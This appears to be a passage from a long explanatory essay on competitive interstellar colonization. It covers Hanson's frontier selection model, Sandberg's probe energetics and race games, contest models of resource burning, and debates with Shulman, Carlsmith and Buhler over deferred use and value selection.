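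Selection removes slow behaviour, and it removes gentle or complicated values only if they cause the slowness. A settler that cares about happy lives and is prepared to race for them stays in front. One that stops at each star to build good homes for everyone falls behind. It may have no reason to regret this if the homes are what it wanted, depending on how much it values the galaxies that others will now reach first. An agent whose value grows linearly with resources might mind very much, while one whose value is close to its ceiling might hardly mind at all.

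*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Guive Assadi, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper offers the spread of farming as a historical parallel. Farming communities fed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they tended to win fights over territory, and farming spread although early farmers were sicker and worse nourished. Assadi lists Hanson's frontier as a possible future of the same kind. Racing could spread across the galaxy as farming spread across the world, without being the best way of life by everyone's standards.

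Hanson allows that some agents might choose to race, wanting to lead no matter what they have to sacrifice, and would calculate the best way to do it. If enough of the first settlers are like this, or if just one or two are and enough generations pass, he expects his equations to describe the frontier very well.

### Why the first ship should wait

The model also contradicts the advice to launch as early as possible. Hanson proves that if the loss rate is constant, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until growth at their oasis starts to slow. For a frontier that has reached steady motion, he proves the same result without assuming a constant loss rate.

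With speed and hardness fixed, the lineage that advances fastest is the one whose resources have doubled the most times per year, on average, since landing. In the example, the 10 years of preparation lower that average, and each year of fast growth raises it. The colony's resources double 10 times in its first 20 years and 20 times in its first 30. If the yearly doublings had continued, waiting until year 40 would have been better still, and the frontier would have moved at 66 percent of light speed. Waiting is worthwhile until growth falls below the average.

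A more general version of the argument compares two rates. Let *g* be the rate at which a colony's resources grow, and *γ* the rate at which a seed loses value for each year its launch is delayed. With both rates constant, sending some seeds Δ*s* years early is worthwhile only if

(e^(*γ*Δ*s*) − 1)/*γ* > (e^(*g*Δ*s*) − 1)/*g*,

which is impossible as long as *g* is at least *γ*. The colony should put everything into growth until *g* has fallen to *γ*, and then send out almost all its seeds together. For a lone settler, *γ* depends on its patience and on what it wants from the stars. At Hanson's frontier, competition determines *γ*, because a seed loses value as the frontier moves away from it. Settlers there have unlimited patience for any investment whose returns keep up with the wave, so the impatient agents that behaved differently when they had no rivals are not among them.

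Hanson applies this to our own departure if the first settlers already have the preferences that selection would eventually favour, or if they simply want their descendants to be among the winners. In that case, he says, they shouldn't leave the solar system "in earnest" until growth at home begins to slow. So far, growth has sped up. In the 2008 chapter he puts the doubling time of the economy at 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, compared with a thousand years under farming, and thinks that another transition might reduce it to two weeks.

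The wait can be short by cosmic standards, because the fast growth at home ends within a few decades in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. After that, a settler in a race should launch its seeds immediately.

Sandberg suggests that rational groups might all wait until their technology stops improving, since a later, faster ship would overtake an earlier one. But once everyone has the same technology, the group with the most resources wins. Weaker groups therefore have a reason to launch early and in secret, whatever they plan to do with the stars.

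### How many generations there would be

Hanson has limited confidence in his assumptions. In 2008 he estimated at least a 5 percent chance that they would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. He says an evolutionary analysis needs enough generations, enough variation between personalities, and enough stability of personality from one generation to the next.

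The number of generations depends on how far a seed can fly. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light years in one trip, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often. Sandberg points out that this gives evolution many generations to work on, whereas the direct flights in his and Armstrong's design involve only a few. That design also needs 40 probes for even the most distant galaxy, while in the example above it takes a million seeds to get one across 100 light years. If Armstrong and Sandberg are closer to the truth, the settlers who arrive will be much like those who sent them, and the founders' choices will matter far more than selection.

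*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that competition would return even with long flights. A probe that gathers matter and copies itself on the way could arrive all over a galaxy at once. In a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, it would reach most of the stars before an inert probe launched 10,000 years earlier, which would have to spread from star to star after landing. The probe could also carry a whole society, which could improve its designs during the trip. A commenter objected that accelerating the gathered matter to the probe's own speed would take a huge amount of energy, and that a straight flight at 99 percent of light speed would beat a winding one at 99.9 percent. The author accepted the energy problem but thought a probe could stop rarely enough to average more than 90 percent of light speed. If so, the number of generations depends on how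 often a probe needs new material, which nobody has estimated well.

Distances between galaxies make this even harder to judge. At the loss rate in the example, getting one seed to Andromeda would require 2^500,000 launches. Space between galaxies has much less dust, so the loss rate there should be lower, but machines also break down on their own. Hanson expects useful oases to become sparse even faster than losses fall, so the frontier would slow down at the edge of a galaxy. His equations assume evenly spread oases and a wave that has been travelling for a long time, so they fit the inside of a large galaxy much better than the gaps between galaxies.

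### Variation, room and control

If every colony copies its founders exactly, no new variation arises, and selection can act only on whatever differences may have existed among the founders. Assadi notes that AI systems could use digital error correction to preserve their values indefinitely, and could go back to an earlier copy if they noticed that their goals had drifted. Carl Shulman makes a related reply to Hanson on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), arguing that settlers can correct errors and that the room for expansion is finite. The limit on room matters because a small difference in speed produces a large lead only over a very long distance.

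Hanson's assumption that nobody is in control is partly a claim about physics. When asked about property rights in the comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that enforcers "arrive too late to matter". He accepted that the race would make settlement too fast. Economists find it harder to say whether settlers claimed land too early under the US Homestead Act, because early arrivals built things that later ones could use. Hanson's frontier has little such infrastructure and little innovation.

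Hanson still thinks control is possible for a while. In the 2008 chapter he describes a crucial era that begins when competitive settlement first becomes feasible. As long as the home system is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced ships after anybody who breaks the rules. Such reprisals become difficult when growth slows, and impossible once a varied enough group of settlers is far enough away. So central control weakens around the time settlers, in his model, have a reason to leave. If a stable government had by then ensured that all settlers had nearly the same personality and kept policing each other for a million years, expansion could be as slow as the settlers liked.

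In a later Overcoming Bias post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a world government might ban distant settlement because independent colonies could undo its management of population, competition and drifting values. But a ban has to work every time, because a single group of descendants that escapes and keeps expanding can cancel all the earlier successes.

Assadi suggests that strong defence, world government, or firm agreements among many parties might let people ignore competition. Hanson's model includes strong defence, but settlers still race because the oases they want have no one there to defend them. Strong defence does let colonists who stay behind keep what they have and live as they please.

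Partial coordination is harder to judge. When the paper appeared in 1998, Wei Dai asked whether regions that cooperate internally would face pressure for speed only at their borders, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long and said someone would have to work out a model. By 2008 he thought an intense race might favour cooperation within narrow "threads", each made up of one group of settlers and its descendants moving outward. Members of a thread would keep strangers out and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis, so they would lose less to crowding than settlers acting alone.

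## How much a race would burn

Settlers at Hanson's frontier can be in a race without knowing it. Two groups that deliberately set out for the same galaxies can work out beforehand how much winning will take, and their goals affect how much they use only if winning takes a lot. A group that loves its home galaxy and a group that cares nothing for it will both use a billionth of what they own if that is enough to win. If winning takes half, only the first has a reason to hold back.

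### From mass to speed

Sandberg's formula for launch speed, √(1 − *f*²) of light speed for a group that makes a share *f* of its mass into probes, follows from a simple energy budget. A probe of mass *m* needs kinetic energy (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²) and *v* is its speed as a share of light speed. The factor γ is 1 for a probe at rest, 2 at 87 percent of light speed and 7 at 99 percent, and it has no upper limit. If the group's total mass is *R*, the probes together weigh *fR*, and the energy available is (1 − *f*)*Rc*², so

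(γ − 1)*f* = 1 − *f*.

Written in terms of γ, the formula is γ = 1/*f*. A group that makes 44 percent of its mass into probes can launch them at 90 percent of light speed. To reach 99 percent of light speed, it can make only 14 percent of its mass into probes, and to reach 99.9 percent, only 4.5 percent.

The probes also have to stop. The best possible rocket, whose exhaust is pure light, needs √((1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*)) kilograms at launch for each kilogram it brings to rest. The table combines the two formulas to show what each extra nine in the speed requires. Its last column gives energy in multiples of the mass-energy of the kilogram that arrives.

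| Speed (share of light speed) | Years behind light after a million light years | Launch mass per kilogram delivered | Launch energy per kilogram delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111,000 | 4.4 kg | 5.6 |
| 99% | 10,100 | 14 kg | 86 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 45 kg | 960 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 141 kg | 9,900 |

Beyond 99 percent, each further nine takes about ten times as much energy and cuts the lag behind light to a tenth.

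A lone settler has little reason to burn resources for extra speed. A ship that maintains 90 percent of light speed can reach about 72 percent of the volume that light can reach, according to *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), and going faster than 99 percent adds less than three percentage points. But if the first to land takes everything, a lead of a few years is worth as much as a lead of a million. By Sandberg's rule for waiting, a speed gain of one part in a billion justifies launching a year later on a trip of a billion light years. A group that is fast enough or early enough can also settle galaxies that its rival's ships can never reach.

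A rival also undermines one way to save energy. A group that wants to finish settling the reachable universe as soon as possible gains nothing by arriving early at the nearer galaxies, so it should send slower probes there and use the energy on the far ones. Sandberg finds that such a group could put 27 percent of its mass into probes and still send the outermost ones at close to light speed. But a competitor that flew to the nearer galaxies at full speed would get there first.

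### Brakes, dust and heat

Real rockets brake far less efficiently than the ideal one in the table. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe would weigh 15 tonnes if it had to stop from 80 percent of light speed, but 1.3 billion tonnes if it had to stop from 99 percent. An antimatter probe stopping from 99 percent would weigh only a few kilograms. Even a perfect launcher would need all the energy the Sun puts out in about two millionths of a second to launch the 15-tonne probe, and half an hour of the Sun's output to launch the heavier one. If fusion is the best rocket anyone can build, probes in a race for every galaxy in range will travel well below 99 percent of light speed.

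A probe might get around this by using a magnetic sail to brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, or by using the gravity of its stars. Armstrong and Sandberg leave both out to be conservative. The expansion of space also slows the probes that travel furthest, without using fuel.

Dust is harder to avoid. Sandberg assumes that a grain destroys a probe if it hits with more energy than it would take to break all the probe's chemical bonds, which is about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. Under this assumption, a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram would destroy a 5-kilogram probe travelling faster than about 91 percent of light speed. To survive the same grain, a probe would need to weigh about 21 kilograms at 99 percent of light speed and about 73 kilograms at 99.9 percent. This rule is rough, since a real impact would damage only a cone-shaped part of the probe. Dust is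 still a reason to build heavier probes, even though the energy limit favours light ones.

The thin gas between the stars also heats the front of the probe. At 87 percent of light speed, it delivers about 46 kilowatts per square metre, some 34 times as much as sunlight at Earth. A narrow probe can go faster before it melts. Sandberg estimates the limit at 99.995 percent of light speed for a cylinder a metre long with a front of one square centimetre, compared with 99.7 percent for his one-metre cube. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* also proposes a needle-shaped probe, which would vaporise small grains with a laser, push the charged remains aside with magnets, and carry 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other systems for each tonne of payload.

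None of this sets a hard ceiling. Sandberg shows that when dust limits a probe's speed, the gap between its top speed and light speed shrinks with the square of its mass. A group with ample resources can therefore keep adding shielding and gaining a little speed until something else stops it, such as drag from the microwave radiation that fills space.

### A rich group and a poor one

Sandberg then lets two groups start from the same place at the same time. He assumes that neither can take what the other has settled. A group that can convert matter into energy could destroy a place rather than give it up, so an invader that wants only resources would end up with a loss.

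With equal technology, the richer group wins because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets and use its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group's best reply is to send fewer, faster probes. Suppose the richer group has 60 units of energy, the poorer group has 40, and there are ten equally good targets. If both spread their energy evenly, the richer group wins every target, by 6 units to 4. The poorer group could instead put 8 units behind each of five targets, and it would win those five if the richer group didn't notice. If the richer group does notice, it can put slightly more than 8 units behind each of the five and still have almost 20 left for the other five, where it has no competition.

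Secrecy and bluffing are therefore very useful to the poorer side, as Sandberg says. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game, after a commander who must divide his troops among several battlefields without knowing the enemy's plan. If both sides randomise optimally how they divide their units, a side with 40 units against 60 wins a third of the targets on average.

The poorer group can also try to win by gathering resources around home before it leaves. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The richer one has 80 percent of a solar system's resources, flies straight there at 83 percent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. By his formula, the poorer group does best to leave after about 12 years, when it has spread six or seven light years and gained about five solar systems' worth of mass. It then arrives 214 years after the start of the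 race. If it gathers for less than 7 years it is still too slow, and if it gathers for more than 40 it can't win even at light speed.

The example assumes that the poorer group can use new resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg warns that a delay could defeat the strategy, and cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years. Over 200 light years, a 40-year delay would use up the faster ship's whole lead. Over 2 million light years it would matter little, because a ship at 99 percent of light speed would arrive nearly 400,000 years before one at 83 percent.

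The richer group loses only because it makes a mistake. It could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them and then launched for the distant target. It wins if it sees its rival's moves in time and copies every one. This result holds for any goals the two groups have, as long as both are willing to spend whatever it takes.

### What speed takes from the prize

Groups racing to settle space wouldn't have to use much of what they could reach. The energy for a launch is proportional to γ − 1, and the resources a group can collect grow with the cube of the distance it has spread, so the radius it has to harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy. Sandberg considers a γ of 100 million, far beyond what any known material could survive. The group would have to harvest a region with a radius 464 times as large as it would for a launch at 87 percent of light speed. If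 the slower launch needed everything within ten light years, the faster one would need everything within 4,640 light years, which is still a small part of the Milky Way and a far smaller part of the reachable universe.

He also calculates how much probe mass a single solar system could send out at 96 percent of light speed if it used itself up completely. Divided among the ten billion trillion stars in the reachable universe, it comes to thousands of tonnes for each star. (He prints 5,400 tonnes, but his own inputs give 54,000.)

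*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* reaches a similar answer with much heavier probes, at about 50 tonnes each. It allows for heavy losses by sending 100 or 1,000 probes to each galaxy, or trillions in total. Launching a trillion of them at 90 percent of light speed would use about half a year of the Sun's output if the launcher wasted no energy.

Sandberg concludes that his results don't support the view that settlement on this scale wastes significant resources. But he concedes that in two situations, sending ever more probes could use up any amount of resources.

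One is a trip so dangerous that almost no probe survives. Losses compound with distance, so if a trip of a certain length takes about 3 probes for one to arrive, a trip ten times as long takes 22,000, and one fifty times as long takes about 5 billion trillion. Losses are therefore either minor or overwhelming, with little in between. On Hanson's frontier, where a million seeds leave for each one that lands, losses are close to overwhelming.

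The other case is a race in which both sides have reached the speed limit, so the result depends on small accidents and on whose probes fail. Each additional probe then improves a group's odds, which depend on how many it sends compared with its rival. Sandberg mentions this case only briefly, but a later disagreement centred on it.

### A contest for a second galaxy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also guessed that a race would burn little, with even groups that never negotiated using only a small fraction of their resources. He was replying online to Wei Dai, who criticized Hanson's paper in 1998 and Christiano's assumption in 2019. As Greenblatt understood it, a group can send a huge number of probes at close to the top speed using very few resources, so burning more doesn't help. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously. The guess fits his broader position that, once people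 have solved AI alignment, the contest over the long-run future is mostly constant-sum for anyone who cares mostly about long-run resources.

Wei Dai first replied with an argument that a language model had produced. According to this argument, a ship's energy rises without limit as it nears light speed, and the fuel needed for braking multiplies the energy required, so a race would force settlers to convert nearly everything into propulsion. Another participant answered that once ships are close enough to light speed, going faster brings no meaningful advantage. Wei Dai thought this seemed right but said that a group could probably still gain by sending more ships, including warships. He offered a small model to illustrate this.

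Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A spends an amount *a* of its half on the race, and player B spends *b*. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending, so A ends up with

*U* = (0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first part is what A keeps at home and the second is what it wins. Economists use the same formula for lobbying contests. A should keep spending until the last unit spent wins one unit, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The same condition for B is *a*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. Both can hold only if *a* equals *b*, and then 4*a*² = *a*, so each spends 0.25. Each burns half of what it owns, gets half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.75.

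If the two had divided the second galaxy without racing, each would have had 1, so both have plenty to gain from an agreement before launch. Without one, low spending doesn't last. If both spend 0.01, either can double its spending and win two thirds of the galaxy instead of half, gaining 0.167 for another 0.01. If both spend 0.25, neither has reason to spend more, because another 0.1 would win only 0.083 more of the galaxy.

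A race burns more when there are more competitors. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, each spends 0.09 of a galaxy on the race, and together they burn nine tenths of the first galaxy. Each ends with 0.11 of a galaxy, compared with 0.2 if nobody had raced.

### A player that doesn't care what it keeps

So far both players value a galaxy they already own as much as one they might win. Each would spend 0.25 even if one wants paperclips and the other wants happy lives.

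Now suppose player A places no value on what it keeps and wants only the second galaxy, perhaps because it cares about expansion itself. A then spends its entire 0.5. By the same condition as before, B's best reply is √0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.21, so A wins 71 percent of the second galaxy.

If B matched A's spending of 0.5, it would get an even split of the prize but end with only 0.5. By spending 0.21, it ends with about 0.59, half from what remains of its home and half from its share of the prize. B could copy A's strategy but has no reason to, since the strategy is good only for somebody who doesn't mind losing their home.

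Less extreme differences work the same way. If A values what it keeps half as much as B does, A spends twice as much, about 0.44 against 0.22, and wins two thirds. An impatient player, by contrast, spends little and wins little, because the second galaxy is millions of years away and worth little to it now.

The formula assumes that extra spending always helps. Suppose instead that it stops helping at some level, for instance because the probes are already as fast as materials allow and every target already has enough of them. If the limit is 0.01 for each player, both spend 0.01. The player that cares nothing for its home would be willing to spend more, but doing so wouldn't help. Each player therefore wins half the second galaxy, despite their different goals. The table shows the results for other limits.

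| Most that a player can usefully spend | Spending of the player that doesn't care about home | Spending of the player that does | First player's share of the prize | Share of the first galaxy burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.50 (no limit) | 0.50 | 0.21 | 71% | 71% |

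A race can therefore be very wasteful without favouring either player. At any limit up to 0.25, the player that loves its home also spends up to the limit, since the prize is worth it. The indifferent player gains an advantage only if extra spending still works beyond the point where its rival would choose to stop. Greenblatt and Wei Dai disagree about where the limit lies, which the contest formula can't determine.

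### How soon extra effort stops paying

Time is one limit on how much energy a race would burn, because collecting energy delays the launch. A racer should stop adding speed when collecting the extra energy would take longer than the flight time it saves. For example, suppose a fleet of a trillion 50-tonne probes is bound for galaxies a million light years away, powered only by the Sun and using a perfectly efficient launcher. Raising its speed from 99.99 to 99.999 percent of light speed takes another 57 years of sunlight and saves 90 years of flight. Going to 99.9999 percent would take 180 more years of sunlight and save only 9 years, so the fleet should launch at 99.999 percent. Reaching that speed uses about 83 years of the Sun's output, less than a hundred-millionth of what the Sun gives off in its lifetime. If the probes needed heavier brakes and shields, the fleet should stop adding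 speed even sooner.

Sending more probes to improve the odds of winning runs into the same limit. If every probe flies at top speed, one that leaves a year later arrives a year later, and it can win only if the earlier ones have failed. A group's chances therefore depend on the energy it has ready when its rival launches, because starlight comes in too slowly to add much in time.

Wei Dai replied that settlers may not be limited to starlight. If a group can feed matter to small black holes and use the radiation they give off, it could turn a star's mass into energy quickly. It might then be able to put a large part of its resources into a race at short notice, and the limit on how much it could usefully burn could be high.

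How much a race can burn also depends on how far settlers can travel in one flight. If they can reach every galaxy directly from home, the most they can burn before launch is the home system. But if there is a practical limit on distance, such as Wei Dai's example of ten times the average gap between neighbouring galaxies, they have to settle the universe in stages, and they can burn what they won in one stage to compete for the next. If two groups compete for one thin shell after another by the contest formula, they burn half a shell's worth each time, and half of everything in the end. If each stage doubles the radius instead, they burn all that they hold, but that is only an eighth of the volume they end up with.

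A race between the probes of *Relativistic Colonization*, which gather matter on the way, could be worse. A probe has to expel most of that matter as exhaust to bring the rest up to its own speed. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe at 99 percent of light speed uses up about 14 kilograms of stationary matter for each kilogram it keeps, the same ratio as for braking. At 99.9 percent it uses up 45. The exhaust streams away in the opposite direction, and a later ship would find it hard to use. The post concludes that competing fleets would burn a large part of the reachable resources, perhaps most of them, as rocket fuel. Burning that much would require ships to catch most of the matter in their path, including the stars, and the post doesn't calculate how much they could catch.

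Another participant in the exchange between Greenblatt and Wei Dai, who had spent some time on the question and moved away from Hanson's view, pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of resources a race would destroy. The papers are consistent with a loss of less than a millionth, if settlers use up most of the starlight during the race but leave the stars alone. The invented example of Hanson's frontier supports this. At 65 percent of light speed, the wave crosses the Milky Way in about 154,000 years, during which a star like the Sun turns only about one part in 100 million of its mass into light.

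The same participant thought that settlers could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, which leaves little time for Hanson's selection to work, although flights between galaxies are more of a problem. They put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of a galaxy's resources at about 30 percent, and added that sending more and more ships to fight over each new system might still have the same result.

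## Whether a settler can expand first and use the resources later

A settler that cares nothing for its home galaxy can use more of it for expansion than one that wants to keep some of it. A settler that wants good lives seems to face this problem at every stop, because a star it turns into homes can't be used to go further. In his 2012 reply to Hanson, Carl Shulman argued that the settler can build the homes later. This strategy, called deferred use, means expanding first and using resources for one's final goal only once the race is over.

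### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagines two neighbouring advanced civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise unsettled universe. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to enlarge their territory as fast as possible, and produce much less welfare, or negative welfare. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, little could be done about it. An even split without waste would be half as good as a universe the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

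Shulman expects a nearly even split, because the Eudaimonians can travel at nearly top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies in range, and only then start producing welfare.

To do this, their probes need an instruction that Locust probes lack. Any probe has to carry AI software, star maps and a technical library, which might fill many exabytes. Shulman guesses that instructions for after the race might add a billionth to that, or one gigabyte per exabyte. These could state what the Eudaimonians want, or just tell the probe to obey orders that will follow behind the frontier. Data is a small part of a probe compared with its engines, fuel and factories, so he suggests that the extra instructions might slow the expansion by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days of travel, while the Locusts travel 10 billion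 light years.

In an endless universe, even that would eventually stop the Eudaimonians from expanding. If the two started ten light years apart, the Locusts' sphere would completely surround the Eudaimonians' after expanding about 10 trillion light years. But cosmic expansion stops both after about 16 billion light years.

Even with a handicap, the Eudaimonians get a galaxy if they start closer to it than the Locusts do, by more than the distance they fall behind on the way. The table applies this rule to every galaxy within 10 billion light years, assuming that both sides leave at the same time, fly straight and have no accidents.

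| Speed handicap | Lag after 10 billion light years | Eudaimonians' share of the galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light years | just under 50% |
| One in 10 billion | 1 light year | 46% |
| One in 2 billion | 5 light years | 31% |
| One in a billion | 10 light years | 13% |
| One in 100 million | 100 light years | 0.01% |

Shulman's guess could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred without doing much harm, but not by a factor of a thousand. Luck reduces the effect of a handicap. If each side's arrival at each galaxy varies at random by about a thousand years, the Eudaimonians still get about 48 percent even with a handicap of one in 100 million. Shulman expects meteorite impacts, supernovae and uneven gaps between stars to matter far more than the lag.

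He also doubts that the Eudaimonians would have to burn as many resources as the Locusts. After launching its probes, a Locust station would keep doing anything it could to help the frontier. It might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes whose observations might briefly speed up the leaders by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would do some of this at first, when the gains exceeded the resources used. The gains shrink as the universe fills, because the leaders have fewer places left to go. There is nowhere further to send anything from the last galaxies, so a settler with a use for them has no reason to burn them.

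### When the waiting can stop

Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that a settler controlling much of the early frontier can end up with much of whatever remains unburned if it first competes as aggressively as everyone else and uses an oasis only when that oasis is too far behind the frontier to make a difference there. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

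Hanson's version also allows the waiting to end much sooner. Ships that leave a settled galaxy at the frontier's own speed never catch up with it, so the galaxy can only help by sending something at light speed, such as advice or laser power. If the frontier moves at 99 percent of light speed, a signal sent from home *t* years after the first launch catches up with it 99*t* light years out. The frontier has 13 billion light years to cover, so home can help for about 130 million years. The figure is somewhat higher in practice, because cosmic expansion slows coasting probes. After that, the Eudaimonians can fill their home galaxy with happy people while their probes still have 99 percent of the distance to go.

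Sending everything onward is also dangerous because, on Hanson's frontier, Eudaimonians who left nothing behind might find that others had permanently settled the places they passed through. They would do better to leave a small group at each stop, which barely slows a lineage down.

The resources also have to be safe until their owners want them. Shulman conceded that defence might interfere with very long plans, such as extracting a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, though a threatened settler could still use up the energy quickly on something worthwhile. Sandberg relies on a scorched-earth threat to rule out invasions, but that threat deters only invaders that want the resources, not those happy to see them destroyed.

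### Burning a galaxy for one percent

Shulman's Locusts want territory quickly. The locusts in Carlsmith's talk also want to consume, for no further purpose, and he uses them to argue that expanding first and using the resources later can fail. Suppose a locust burns most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Even a paperclip maker would think this crazy, because it wanted to make the galaxy into paperclips. If the extra speed wins races to new galaxies, the locust gets ahead by a method that no settler with a use for galaxies wants to copy.

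But a settler with a use for galaxies would sometimes burn them as a locust does. Suppose burning a galaxy raises the settler's chance of winning each of *n* other galaxies by *q*, so that the expected gain is *nq* galaxies. A settler with linear value should burn it if *nq* is greater than 1, while a locust burns it if *nq* is greater than zero. If a billion galaxies are still to be won and the chance of winning each rises by one in a million, the expected gain is a thousand galaxies, and both settlers burn the galaxy. If only 100 are left and the chance of winning each rises by half a percentage point, the expected gain is half a galaxy, and only the locust burns it.

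The locust therefore has an advantage wherever burning a galaxy wins something, but less than another galaxy. If that happens only near the end, when few galaxies are left to win, it affects only a small part of the universe. It would happen nearly everywhere if each galaxy were useful only for reaching its closest neighbours. Settlers could then match the locust, but doing so would be pointless because they would burn most of what they had won. If each stage took them 1 percent further from their starting point and required burning everything behind them, only about 3 percent of the final volume would be left unburned. With stages of 10 percent, about a quarter would be left.

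Speed alone probably doesn't use up so many resources. Going from 98 to 99 percent of light speed takes energy equivalent to about twice a ship's mass. A galaxy converted entirely into energy could give that boost to a fleet weighing half as much as the galaxy, not counting fuel for braking. Carlsmith says that he isn't an expert on the physics, and that some people he knows are very optimistic about it. A locust that enjoys building weapons will never tire of an arms race, so the objection is more convincing if winning depends on the number of ships or weapons.

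He also admits that locusts are an odd case, and that choosing them is a little like cheating because he can give the rival any possible values. Real competition may never produce locusts. But he sees a gradual pressure towards them, since agents that come to value growth and power for their own sake may do better than agents that value them as means. Under the rule above, a settler that has come to care half as much about keeping galaxies will burn one for an expected gain of half a galaxy.

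### Settlers who mind the expansion itself

In Shulman's story, the Eudaimonians don't object to anything their probes do on the way. Jim Buhler, who has written a series of posts on how competition for space selects among values, thinks many agents would object. He argues that some values are better suited to grabbing territory than others, so the civilisations that hold the most territory will tend to have those values. Selection can happen between civilisations or among groups within one, and Buhler thinks there is far more room for it within a civilisation, unless that civilisation fixes its values early. He treats Shulman's argument as the main reason this selection effect might be small.

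In Buhler's example, two groups compete for the same region of space. One, with "humane values", wants pleasure and similar goods but also wants to avoid suffering. The other, the "positive utilitarians", wants the same goods and has nothing it wants to avoid. The first group estimates that if it only maximised the goods it wants, it would cause *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value. Buhler calls *x*/10 its disvalue penalty. The second group's penalty is zero, so it can launch right away, while the first wants to spend time and resources on making the expansion less harmful, or on deciding whether to expand at all.

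Buhler accepts that the humane group could postpone some of its concerns. It can work out how to create happy minds after the race, if it is patient enough. But he lists several things that it can't put off:

- It has to think about conflict with other agents before it meets them.
- The software that runs the expansion might itself suffer, so the group has to deal with that before using it.
- Its values might drift, or an enemy might tamper with them, and a mind designed to produce happiness may be only a small error away from producing misery.
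- It may mind suffering that it causes more than suffering that it fails to prevent, and launching is something it does.

Other dislikes carry a penalty too, but Buhler expects it to be smaller. Someone who wants buildings and hates trees is unlikely to create trees by accident, whereas something like pain could be useful for many tasks.

Whether suffering during expansion is a reason to stay home depends on how much of it there is and how heavily the group weighs it. Suppose the machinery of expansion uses a millionth of the resources the group settles and, per unit of resources, suffers as intensely as the people who live there later enjoy life. A group that weighs suffering and happiness equally then loses a millionth of the expansion's value. One that counts suffering a thousand times as heavily loses 0.1 percent. Only a group that counts it more than a million times as heavily should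 prefer to stay home.

In 2012, a commenter raised a version of this worry with Shulman, asking whether the probes might be sentient and whether running out of energy might feel to them like starving to death. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing, and that factories and weapons don't do much computing either. He thought that even if the control software were about as miserable as possible, the later lives would outweigh its misery because they would get so much more of the resources. The commenter decided that he had been somewhat too pessimistic.

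This reply shows that the expansion may be worth the suffering it causes, but Buhler's main concern is that the humane group will lose the race. A group loses no territory by regretting the suffering if it still launches on time, but it may lose a lot if it stops to prevent the suffering. If two groups start ten light years apart and fly at nearly light speed, with no accidents, a group that leaves a year late wins 45 percent of the galaxies. One that leaves five years late wins 25 percent, and one that leaves ten years late wins almost none. The late group loses much less if arrival times vary by much more than the delay.

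Like an agent unsure of its goals, the humane group can do some of its thinking while its probes are in flight. If a probe travels at 99 percent of light speed to a galaxy 10 million light years away, a signal sent up to about 100,000 years after launch will still arrive before it. The group can use that time to work out how the probe should treat whoever it meets and how to run its factories without causing suffering. It can't put off these decisions for the machines that mine its home system and build the launchers. A probe that accepts later orders may also accept forged ones, so Buhler's point about tampering applies here too.

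Buhler expects humane settlers to join the others and push for more caution from within, but he thinks those who slow the project down would gradually lose their places in it, leaving only the ones who don't push very hard.

Commenters on Buhler's posts have questioned how strongly selection would shape settlers' values. One argued that even strong selection wouldn't make civilisations with very different starting values end up morally alike. Another noted that if the founders' values stay fixed, settlers will be about as expansionist as the most expansionist founder, but no more so. A third cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a society needs tolerance, openness to criticism and respect for truth to keep gaining knowledge, so successful expanders would also make moral progress. Deutsch's argument would be weaker on Hanson's frontier, where technology has stopped improving and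 new knowledge no longer helps settlers win races. Buhler is deeply uncertain how strong the selection is.

### Whether the instructions survive the trip

Expanding first and using the resources later only works if later settlers still want what the founders wanted. In the 1998 mailing list discussion, one participant predicted that mutations would turn some self-replicating pioneers into squatters. Hanson found that plausible but said it was unclear how much such machines would mutate.

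The instruction to stop and build homes is more vulnerable to copying errors than the rest of a probe's program. An error in the navigation software or the factory designs tends to kill the lineage, so selection removes it. But a probe that loses the instruction to build homes flies just as well, and the loss has no visible effect until the race is over. Selection therefore won't preserve the instruction, and its survival depends entirely on error correction.

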